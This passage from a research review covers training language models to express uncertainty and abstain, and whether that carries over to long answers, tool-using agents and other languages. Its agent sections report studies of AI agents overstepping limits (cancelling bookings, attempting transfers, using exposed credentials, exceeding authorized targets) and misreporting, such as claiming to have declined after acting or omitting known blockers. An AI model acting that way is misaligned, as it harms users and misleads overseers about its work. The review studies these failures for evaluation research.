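Suppose a claim ends in "born in 1950", and the model gives 1950 a probability of 0.6, other years 0.3 in total, and unrelated continuations 0.1. The score for "1950" is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. If the model is certain of the other words, the claim's uncertainty is 0.33. Claims in the most uncertain quarter of the dataset count as unfamiliar.

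One version of the method, UNIT-cut, deletes these unfamiliar claims from the training answers. The other, UNIT-ref, leaves the answers unchanged but adds a list of the claims at the end, introduced as points the model isn't sure about. Wu, Ni and colleagues used both versions to train models on human-written answers about subjects such as biomedicine and finance, in some runs with general instruction data added. They then tested the models on two tasks that weren't in the training data, writing biographies and describing things that have no Wikipedia page.

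After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on all of the specialist answers in their original form, 50% of the claims in its biographies were correct. This rose to 71% when UNIT-cut had removed the unfamiliar claims from the training answers. An automated judge found the UNIT-cut answers less informative. With Qwen2.5-14B, the gain was only about five points. Training a model to write only what is familiar therefore improved accuracy well outside the training subjects, especially for Llama, the weaker model.

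UNIT-ref's results are more informative about transfer because they show separately how well the models reported their own uncertainty and how well they identified errors. The lists matched the models' uncertainty scores with a balanced accuracy of 57–72%, where 50% is chance, but matched actual errors with only about 50–55%. The models had learned to report their uncertainty on unfamiliar tasks, but that uncertainty predicted errors poorly. Even with the best possible threshold, the uncertainty scores would have identified errors with a balanced accuracy of only 57–66%. Faithful calibration has the same problem, and more training on the same labels would not solve it.

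### A confidence for each sentence or claim

A written doubt is either present or absent, so the developer can't adjust it later. Some methods instead attach a degree of confidence to each part of the answer. An early example, Linguistic Calibration (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), used reinforcement learning to train models to write phrases such as "I am 70% sure" within long answers. These phrases are easy to read but hard for a program to extract and compare with a threshold.

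*LoVeC* therefore has the model rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The main reward is the average logarithmic score over the sentences, the same kind of score that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used for single answers. A small bonus for correctness makes it less rewarding to write false sentences with low confidence. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the models exploited the reward, since the length and accuracy of the answers stayed about the same.

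They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildHallu, a set of descriptions of things that users had asked chatbots about. The next table shows results on new WildHallu questions and on two unseen sets. Every method rated the same fixed texts. The first number is a version of ECE for partly correct sentences, and the second is the rank correlation between confidence and correctness.

| Method | WildHallu | Biographies (unseen) | PopQA, long version (unseen) |
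|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 / 0.51 | 0.26 / 0.56 | 0.26 / 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.03 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.65 | 0.06 / 0.63 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.05 / 0.60 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.02 / 0.63 |
| Agreement among sampled answers (LUQ) | 0.22 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.63 |

Calibration learned by reinforcement learning or preference training carried over almost fully to the unseen sets, while the SFT version's calibration got much worse. Like the training data, the unseen sets consist of descriptions of people and things, so this is a smaller shift than from trivia to medicine. The model's confidence ratings also depend on its earlier ones. When the researchers hid the ratings it had given to earlier sentences, the rank correlation on WildHallu fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

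Wu and colleagues also trained claim-level confidence in their work on behavioral calibration, by rewarding the product or the minimum of the claims' confidences.

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have the model reason about its uncertainty before it writes the answer. The model lists candidate claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The system removes claims below a threshold, and the model writes the final text from the rest. Their method, CURE, trains these skills in stages.

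1. SFT and a first round of reinforcement learning teach the model to produce relevant claims that someone could check.
2. Preference training teaches the confidence. Both responses in a pair contain the same claims, but the better one has corrected confidences.
3. A second round of reinforcement learning improves the claims. The updates skip the words and numbers that express confidence, so this stage doesn't directly change them.

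In the last stage, each claim receives a reward of 1 − ε if it is correct and −ε if it is wrong, with ε set to 0.6. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right, which encourages the model to leave out less certain claims. A reward for declining a short question sets a threshold in the same way.

Liu and Wang separated the stages because a combined reward failed. When they added a Brier score for every claim to the reward for correctness, about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. One cause was that most claims became correct during training, so high confidence was usually right. The other was that the sampled answers contained different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflected those claims rather than how well the confidences fitted. RLCR uses much the same combination successfully for short answers, where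 each response has only one claim to score. A reward that works for one claim may therefore fail when it applies to many at once.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CURE raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.67 on FactBench, a set of real user requests, and from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact. On biographies, factual accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but the confidence scores were slightly worse than those derived from the untrained model's word probabilities, with AUROC falling from 0.69 to 0.68 and ECE rising from 0.12 to 0.19. Liu and Wang attribute the untrained model's good calibration on biographies to its uniformly low confidence, which could explain its ECE but not its AUROC. With Qwen3-4B, AUROC on biographies did improve, from 0.51 to 0.67. The main experiments all tested long answers, so they don't show whether the confidence would carry over to short questions.

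### Choosing between training and checking afterwards

A developer can also estimate uncertainty after the model has written an answer, without training the model further. This avoids having to transfer a trained behavior, although an abstention threshold may still need adjusting for each subject. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) compares ways to apply methods designed for short answers to long ones. The most effective way was to split the answer into claims, write several questions about each claim, have the model answer them, and average the resulting uncertainty scores. Applying a short-answer method to the original request worked worst.

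Even the better versions were less useful on long answers than on TriviaQA, and less useful on varied subjects than on biographies. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives two reasons why such methods are hard to extend to long answers. First, claims in different samples don't correspond one to one, because one sample may split a claim that another states in a single sentence, or merge it with others. Second, the probability of a text depends on its length and phrasing, so a passage of several sentences has no stable probability. The extra sampling is also slow. *LoVeC* processed its test set about 20 times faster than the sampling method LUQ.

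Training on long answers is the better starting point for a product that mostly writes reports, because in *UNCLE* models trained on short answers almost never expressed doubt about facts they didn't know. If a program will filter the text, a confidence score for each sentence or claim is better than written doubts, because the developer can change the threshold for a new subject without retraining. SFT by itself transferred poorly in *LoVeC*, so preference training or reinforcement learning should follow it.

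If the same model must also answer short questions, a mix is worth trying, but the developer should compare it with both unmixed versions. The mix worked well for Llama but lowered Mistral's results on short questions by several points. Estimating doubt after the model has answered makes most sense for closed models, and for important reports where the delay doesn't matter. It can also supplement training. Averaging *LoVeC*'s confidence with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by about five points, though calibration sometimes got slightly worse.

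Whichever method the developer chooses, a paired test like *UNCLE*'s on the intended subject would show whether the model expresses doubt about the right facts in both short and long answers. Checking with GPT-4o cost Yang and colleagues only $0.46 per 100 answers. Compiling the reference facts is harder, and they should include some that the model knows.

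## Checking agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a shop's order system and reading each result before deciding what to do next. Abstention training on single questions only partly prepares a model for this. If the model can search, it should often look up what it doesn't know instead of declining to answer. An agent may also find that a task is impossible after starting it. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent may cancel first and then find that no window seat is left. It can honestly admit this, but the traveller has already lost the original booking. A reliable agent would check availability before cancelling, stop or ask if the plan can't work, and report any part of the task it did not do.

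### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a task takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. The chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A model that is well calibrated on single answers could correctly state 95% confidence at every step of a task it completes only 60% of the time. If it also stated 95% confidence in the finished task, it would be overconfident by 35 percentage points. A rule that lets the agent continue whenever its confidence in a step is at least 80% would approve every step, even in the 40% of attempts that fail.

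Small calibration errors also compound across steps. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each step of a ten-step task, but its true reliability is 90% per step. If it multiplies its confidences correctly, it will estimate a 60% chance of completing the task, when the true chance is 35%. An error of five points per step becomes an error of 25 points for the task.

Multiplying the confidences of individual steps often gives the wrong probability of finishing a task. For ten steps that are each 95% reliable, it gives 60%. But an agent that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective reliability of 97.5% per step and finishes 78% of its tasks. If all the errors have one cause, such as misreading the request, the steps fail together and the task can succeed 95% of the time. If no two errors ever occur in the same task, it succeeds only 50% of the time. Training on single questions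 can't teach a model which of these cases it is in. The right confidence also changes as the agent works. If errors are independent, an agent that has confirmed its first five steps has a 77% chance of finishing correctly, up from 60% at the start.

### Few direct tests

None of the four main studies of agents ran the obvious experiment, which is to train a model to abstain or state its confidence on ordinary questions, without tools, and then test it as an agent. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) came closest, because it trained search agents on question answering and then changed the questions and the search tool. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) improved the software around a model but didn't change the model. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) only measured existing models, and *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang,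 2026) evaluated existing agents and some rules for when to stop.

| Study | What it trained or changed | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | Model weights, on questions answered with a search tool | New questions, then live web search |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompts, control flow and stopping rules | New tasks of the same kinds |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | 17 models on paired tasks |
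| Luo, Wen and Wang | Stopping rules | Shopping, command-line and question-answering tasks |

Arora and colleagues' Minesweeper model stayed cautious on longer puzzles, but it had been trained on Minesweeper. The evidence therefore shows what a transferred skill would have to achieve in agents, but provides much less information about whether training on plain questions produces that skill.

### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

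Xuan and colleagues first asked whether tools make a model overconfident in general. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. For each tool, they compared the plain model, the same model prompted to use the tool, and a version trained to use it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but not calibration.

They then averaged each version's stated confidence over the questions that all three got wrong, so the ideal score is zero. The table gives this average, with accuracy on the whole test set in brackets.

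| Test set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 (16%) | 0.90 (34%) | 0.95 (43%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 (19%) | 0.91 (22%) | 0.97 (27%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 (12%) | 0.92 (4%) | 0.87 (18%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 (16%) | 0.90 (6%) | 0.88 (20%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 (63%) | 0.91 (49%) | 0.89 (77%) |

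Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for the answer. When a program crashes, the error is evidence that something is wrong.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the subject along with the tool, so part of the difference could come from comparing factual questions with mathematics. Prompting the model to use code also made it less accurate, and some of its drop in confidence may reflect trouble using the tool. The measure covers only wrong answers, so it can't show whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones any better. Code reduced the model's overconfidence, but the model was still badly overconfident, at 87% sure of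 its wrong answers.

The result means that a threshold chosen for a model without tools won't suit the same model with tools, and one threshold probably won't suit both search and code.

### A calibration reward for search agents

To correct the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues trained agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In training, the agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, answered the question and stated its confidence. They tried several rewards, including RLCR, which penalizes misplaced confidence. They then tested the agents on new questions from SimpleQA-verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The results here are for the 3-billion-parameter model.

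| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| RLCR with a third of the confidence penalty | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 35.8% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| MSCR (their own reward) | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 |

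RLCR produced very good calibration but lost about half of the accuracy on Natural Questions. Under RLCR, an agent that has a 20% chance of being right and reports that confidence gets only 0.04 points on average, while a hopeless answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the agent gains little from a difficult search. With a third of the penalty, the same attempt scores about 0.15 points. Damani and colleagues saw no such loss of accuracy when they used RLCR on questions without tools, so a reward that works for single answers may need adjusting for agents.

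MSCR, short for margin-separated calibration reward, widens the gap between right and wrong answers. With *q* as the stated confidence, a correct answer earns

1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)

and a wrong answer earns −β₂ × *q*². The least confident correct answer therefore earns at least one point more than any wrong one. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the whole reward simplifies to

(1 + β) × *z* − β × (*q* − *z*)²,

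where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is RLCR with more weight on correctness. At β = 0.5 it is exactly 1.5 times the version with a third of the penalty, which helps explain why the last two rows of the table are so close. If the two weights differ, the best policy is no longer to state the true probability. With β₁ twice β₂, an agent that is right half the time does best by stating 67%.

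On the new questions, using MSCR instead of the correct-or-not reward cut ECE from 0.44 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.29 to 0.11 for Qwen3-4B. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.84 and from 0.87 to 0.93, respectively, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. The improvements in calibration and in ranking answers by confidence therefore carried over to unfamiliar questions with the same tool.

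All three agents were even better calibrated on the new questions than on Natural Questions, and the agents without calibration training also ranked their answers better there. This suggests that the new set was easier to judge. Obscure facts are often missing from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and when a search finds nothing relevant, the agent can tell that its answer may be wrong.

The trained agents' confidence was also coarser than these scores suggest. The 3-billion-parameter agent had an ECE of 0.192 and a Brier score of 0.191 on SimpleQA-verified, and the two measures are nearly equal in most of the other results. This happens when a model states almost only 0% or 100% confidence, because both measures then equal the share of answers for which it chose the wrong extreme. A developer adjusting the confidence threshold for answering would find few values between those extremes.

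Xuan and colleagues next replaced the Wikipedia copy with a commercial web search service, keeping the SimpleQA-verified questions. Accuracy jumped to between 70% and 85%. The agents trained with MSCR were about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone, and still better calibrated. The tool did change in this test, but only from one search engine to another.

The paper also describes its method as generalizing to mathematics with a code interpreter. That experiment trained a new agent on the new task with the same reward, so it shows that the reward also works there, but not that calibration learned on search transfers to code. The training mostly improved the overall level of confidence rather than how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On MATH-500, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06, but AUROC rose only from 0.62 to 0.64. On the two harder AIME sets, ECE stayed above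 0.5.

Agents can also be trained to recognize when they need help, which is a different skill. Xuan and colleagues tested MASH, an existing method that penalizes unnecessary searches so that the model learns when its own knowledge is enough. With MASH, the 3-billion-parameter agent's ECE on the new questions was 0.59, almost the same as without it. An agent may correctly judge that it needs to search and still misjudge what it finds.

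### Tasks that an agent should not finish

All of those questions had an answer, so the agents never had to abandon a task. Liu and colleagues tested whether agents abandon tasks when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete the first task in each pair. The second is the same except for one change to the instruction, the stored data or the available tools, which makes it wrong to complete the task. For example, a detail may be missing, or two documents may contradict each other.

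The agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%. If a task would change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, a program also checks whether the agent took the critical action. The table shows three of the 17 models and the average of all 17.

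| Model | Sound tasks completed | Unsound tasks declined | Both tasks in the pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leading models pass the same share of pairs but fail in different ways, which a single score would not show. If completing one task in a pair were independent of declining the other, the average model would pass about 0.806 × 0.591 = 48% of pairs. It actually passes 46%, so being good at a task does not help a model recognize when to decline it.

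The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something in the environment. They correctly declined 58.5% of the unsound tasks that involved such a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* similarly found that models did not respond to the consequences of errors in single answers.

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs on unsound tasks by what the agent did and what it told the user.

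| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined and said so | 59.9% |
| Went ahead without declining | 19.7% |
| Held back from the action but never said so | 17.8% |
| Took the action, then told the user it had declined or stopped | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but the most dangerous, because it falsely reassures the user about something that may be impossible to undo. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three called a tool to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped the payment.

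In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already read about the problem in a tool's output but carried on. More training in recognizing missing information may therefore help little in these cases.

According to Liu and colleagues, Luo, Wen and Wang approached the same question by making some tasks impossible in existing tests, namely an online shopping test, a command-line test and AbstentionBench. The obstacle is either in the instruction, such as a false premise, or in the environment, such as an item that the shop doesn't sell. They measured whether agents stop and how quickly. Speed has no equivalent in single questions, but it matters for agents because one that gives up after fifty useless steps has wasted time and money and had more chances to do damage.

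### Selecting for abstention alone

Chen and colleagues tried to improve an agent's decisions. They used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, on command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench and on customer service for a simulated shop. Some tasks had a blocker that made them impossible. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. To earn credit on an impossible task, the agent had to identify the blocker, invent no result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason.

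In a first test on the command-line tasks, the agent identified the blocker in 84.4% of cases but met all the conditions in only 40.6%. Chen and colleagues point to the same gap in a 2026 security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent acknowledged that using exposed credentials might be unauthorized, but the activity continued.

Two automated searches revised the agent's harness, the prompts and software that control how the agent works, and left the model's weights unchanged. Each search tried three new versions in each of eight rounds and kept the best. One counted only correct abstentions on blocked tasks, while the other also counted the possible tasks that the agent solved. Arrows show the change from the starting harness to the selected one.

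| Tasks | Selected for | Blocked tasks used in the search | Possible tasks used in the search | New blocked tasks | New possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Abstention only | 45.3% → 93.8% | – | – | 55.6% solved |
| Command line | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% | – | 63.7% solved |
| Shop | Abstention only | 42.2% → 60.9% | – | 25.0% → 25.0% | 59.4% → 28.1% |
| Shop | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% | 31.3% | 59.4% solved |

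Selecting for abstention alone gave the largest gains on the tasks used in the search. On new tasks in the shop, it gave no gains, and the agent solved fewer than half as many of the possible tasks as before. Including solved tasks in the selection prevented this drop, but the gain on new blocked tasks was only two out of 32.

That is too little to count as transfer. With 32 tasks, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Scores also vary between runs, and the two searches started eight points apart on the same 64 command-line tasks. It is also unclear whether the gain in solving possible tasks carried over. On 17 further command-line tasks, the harness selected for both goals solved 58.8% over three runs, compared with 64.7% in a single run before the search. There was no test on new blocked command-line tasks, so the rise to 93.8% may only reflect adjustment to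 those 64 tasks.

Blockers that the agent could discover only by starting work were the hardest. Even when abandoning for the wrong reason counted as correct, the agent in the shop correctly abandoned 24% of these tasks with the harness selected for both goals, compared with 67–68% when the blocker was visible earlier. On 11 new tasks of this kind, every harness scored zero. Liu and colleagues, however, found that a problem's type predicted its difficulty but its timing didn't. Their models passed 67% of pairs in which a needed tool was missing and 28% of those with conflicting evidence. The two findings are compatible if the late blockers in the shop were mostly conflicts, such as an order that turns out to belong to someone else.

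Chen and colleagues also asked the agent separately how likely each task was to be possible. On new shop tasks, the AUROC of these estimates rose from 0.63 to 0.86 with the harness selected for abstention alone, and to 0.83 with the one selected for both goals. With the abstention-only harness, the agent told possible tasks from blocked ones at least as well as with the other, but it solved half as many tasks. Accurate estimates of whether a task is possible don't guarantee good decisions during it, so a calibration test can't replace a test of the agent's work.

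Their study also shows how testers can mistake a harness's behavior for the agent's. They built one harness that detected blockers in the environment and wrote the abandonment notice itself. A simple check counted the agent as having stopped on 53 of 64 tasks, although the agent had written none of the notices. Such a safeguard can be useful in a product, but its success is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

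A single neutral request to reconsider helped in the shop. The agent corrected 58% of its wrong judgments about whether a task was possible and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones.

### Obstacles that go unreported

Training that makes an agent take fewer improper actions may not make it better at reporting obstacles, though both behaviors seem to be forms of honesty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares two new models with their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

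OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior in a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes its summary, which says the models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Because the models know about the obstacles they leave out, the problem is not a lack of self-knowledge that better calibration could fix.

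A user can't tell such a report from a report of finished work. Training a model to admit a lie when someone asks, as in Chaurasia and colleagues' experiments, may not help either, since the user has no reason to ask.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to. Similarly, the prompt alone produced most of Abstain-R1's correct refusals in the Minecraft test. Developers who use the models through other software would need to add similar instructions.

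The two generations of this commercial model differ in many ways, so comparing them can't identify the cause. The comparison does show that progress on one kind of honest behavior is no evidence of progress on another. The previous generation had improved greatly in restraint. OpenAI tested models on difficult or impossible tasks modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user before consequential decisions. These models are newer than any in *AgentAbstain*, so its scores may understate what current agents can do.

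### Running the missing experiment

The tasks and code of *AgentAbstain* are public, so a developer could test whether abstention training on plain questions transfers to agents that use tools. One copy of a model would learn when to abstain on trivia questions, without tools, and a second copy would get the same amount of ordinary training. Both would then attempt all 263 pairs of tasks with the same harness and prompt. In the benchmark, the difference between the top two models had a margin of error of about six percentage points, so an experiment of this size could detect a moderate effect but not a small one.

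The developer should count completed tasks, correct refusals, silent stops and false reports separately. Asking the model for its confidence at the start, halfway through and at the end of each task would also help. If the answer is about 95% every time, the model is applying its confidence on single answers to a task with many steps.

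## Checking other languages

Most of the training questions described so far are in English. When a user asks a question in another language, such as Swahili, the model's activations may no longer differ between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. Its stated confidence may no longer match its accuracy, in which case a threshold chosen in English may not work. The model may also fail to say "I don't know", or the Swahili equivalent, when it should. Any of these failures can occur without the others.

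### Asking the same questions in each language

A fair comparison needs parallel questions, which ask the same thing in every language. Otherwise a difference between English and Thai could mean that the questions in one language were easier. Two common parallel sets are MKQA, a human translation of Natural Questions, and Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions.

A mistranslated question may have no correct answer, so a confident wrong answer to it can make a model look worse calibrated than it is. Fluent machine translation has the opposite effect and makes the drop from English look smaller. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same reading questions in several versions. Average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% after translation by a language model and 94.1% after translation by people. In Tamil, accuracy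 was 15.3 percentage points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the machine one. Machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording, so a team that translates its own test this way will tend to underestimate the drop.

Models are also less accurate outside English. When a model gets few answers right, it may score well on calibration or abstention just by stating low confidence or declining almost every time.

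### A probe trained in French

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether the internal signal crosses languages. They trained a probe to predict whether a model's French answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to five other languages. French let them test a close relative, Spanish, as well as English, the main language of most models' training data. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations **h** from all layers, with learned weights *α*, and turns it into a confidence:

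*p* = σ(**v** · Σₗ *α*ₗ**h**ₗ + *b*),

where **v** and *b* are also learned and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with the probe reading activations at the end of the answer. The AUROC in brackets is that of a probe trained on the test language itself, calculated from the published differences.

| Language | MKQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Global-MMLU: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
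|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training) | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 (0.77) | 0.21 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 (0.80) | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 (0.79) | 0.31 |

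The probe ranked answers better than chance in every language. Kyriakou and colleagues repeated the test, training on each of the six languages in turn. Ranking transferred best between related languages with the same script, while calibration transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. One can therefore transfer well between two languages when the other does not, as happened between subjects.

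The French results fit these patterns only loosely. On MKQA, the probe ranked Russian answers better than English ones, despite the different script. Its ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20 in Spanish, where the model was exactly as accurate as in French. The probe was worst calibrated in Russian on Global-MMLU. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.64 for answers that were right 22% of the time.

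A probe trained on Japanese reached an AUROC of 0.87 on MKQA, so the activations contained information about whether an answer was correct, but the French probe missed most of it. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, ranked Japanese answers better than the French probe did, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its ECE was 0.56. The French probe's ECE was 0.16, worse than the 0.12 from always giving zero. Some of the apparent errors in Japanese may come from the grading, because the grading model agreed less well with native speakers in Japanese, and its mistakes were mostly correct answers marked wrong.

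Using activations from the end of the question instead lowered the probe's ECE in eight of the ten tests on unseen languages, but never improved how well it ranked answers. Removing the middle layers from the average hurt performance most, which fits other evidence that models represent different languages most similarly in those layers.

All six languages are fairly well represented in training data. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, included Khmer and Lao, but their probes detected false premises, not likely errors. At the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where transfer worked best, a probe trained in English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer. Much of this kind of loss comes from a simple offset between languages. A developer can correct for it by shifting each Khmer activation **x** by the difference between the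 two languages' averages:

**x**′ = **x** + (**μ**_English − **μ**_Khmer).

This correction improved transfer considerably, and a linear map fitted on parallel questions nearly closed the remaining gap. Neither correction requires labels for which Khmer questions have false premises.

### Training self-knowledge in English

A probe doesn't change the model's own reports of what it knows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained those reports on English trivia and then tested them in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The model answers a TriviaQA question in one conversation and, in another, says yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. A "yes" earns 2 points if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A "no" earns 1 point in either case, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. The training method makes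 many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, then moves the weights towards the copies that score best.

Park and colleagues measure how well the yes-or-no replies separate right answers from wrong ones. If *H* is the share of correctly answered questions that get a "yes" and *F* is the share of wrongly answered ones that do, then

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A *d*′ of 0 is chance, and 1 is moderate discrimination. The English column below uses Natural Questions, the source of the questions in the other three columns.

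| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.34 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.44 → 0.72 |

Discrimination improved in every language, but the average gain outside English was less than a third of the gain in English. The models answered at most 11% of the Chinese, Korean and Spanish questions correctly, so *H* depends on a small share of the questions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, transferred less consistently and raised *d*′ in four of the six cases.

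The model's tendency to answer "no" when it didn't know the answer transferred much less evenly. The published scores imply that the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model answered "no" for 77% of the English trivia questions it got wrong. On MKQA, it did so for 63–65% of the questions it got wrong in Korean, 33–42% in Spanish and at most 9% in Chinese. Training made the model better at separating the Chinese questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but it still answered "yes" to almost all of them.

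Ordinary fine-tuning can worsen calibration in other languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* that SFT on widely used languages could raise confidence considerably in languages with little training data, while barely improving accuracy. They reduced the problem with label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. Label smoothing isn't a dependable fix, though, since Du and colleagues saw no benefit from it in their training runs.

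### Declining to answer in other languages

Early work on abstention across languages mostly changed how models were prompted rather than training them to abstain. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) first tested existing methods on translated exam and common-sense questions. The share of correct decisions to answer or abstain was up to 20.5% lower in languages with little training data, such as Nepali and Tamil, than in widely used ones. When asked to state its confidence, the multilingual model Aya-13B often gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in the languages with little training data, which makes a confidence threshold useless for deciding when to abstain.

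Their own method has the model propose an answer, write three comments on it in languages related to the question's language, and then decide whether the answer is right. On the exam questions in low-resource languages, GPT-4 made the right decision 67.8% of the time when the comments were in related languages, 63.1% when they were in random languages and 61.7% when they were in English. In widely used languages, the method led to the right decision 78.5% of the time. A successor, *CausalAbstain* (2025), is also applied while the model is answering. Its multilingual version makes ten requests to the model per question, twice as many as Feng and colleagues' method.

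Xiao and colleagues found that models often fail to act on the internal signal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled 31% of false-premise questions correctly in English, 20% in Vietnamese and under 1% in Lao. A hint that the premise might be false raised these figures to 42%, 44% and 2%. The comparison used only false-premise questions, so it doesn't show whether the hint also made the model doubt true premises.

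Models don't seem to make up for weaker knowledge in a language by refusing more often. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of open-ended medical questions, GPT-4o explicitly declined none of 400 questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. Some of those refusals may reflect the provider's safety policies.

These experiments don't show whether refusal training in English carries over to other languages. Park and colleagues trained yes-or-no judgments, and tested only in English whether that training carried over to saying "I don't know". A direct test would be to train a model to refuse in English, then count its refusals separately for known and unknown questions in each other language.

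### The cost of an English threshold

Du and colleagues studied decision models, which developers fine-tune to return a probability for each option of a question. Software acts on those probabilities, for instance by passing a request to a person when the highest probability is below a threshold. For each of the 25 models, the researchers chose the threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, then used it in 13 other languages. The table shows averages for some of these languages, with changes from English in percentage points.

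| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
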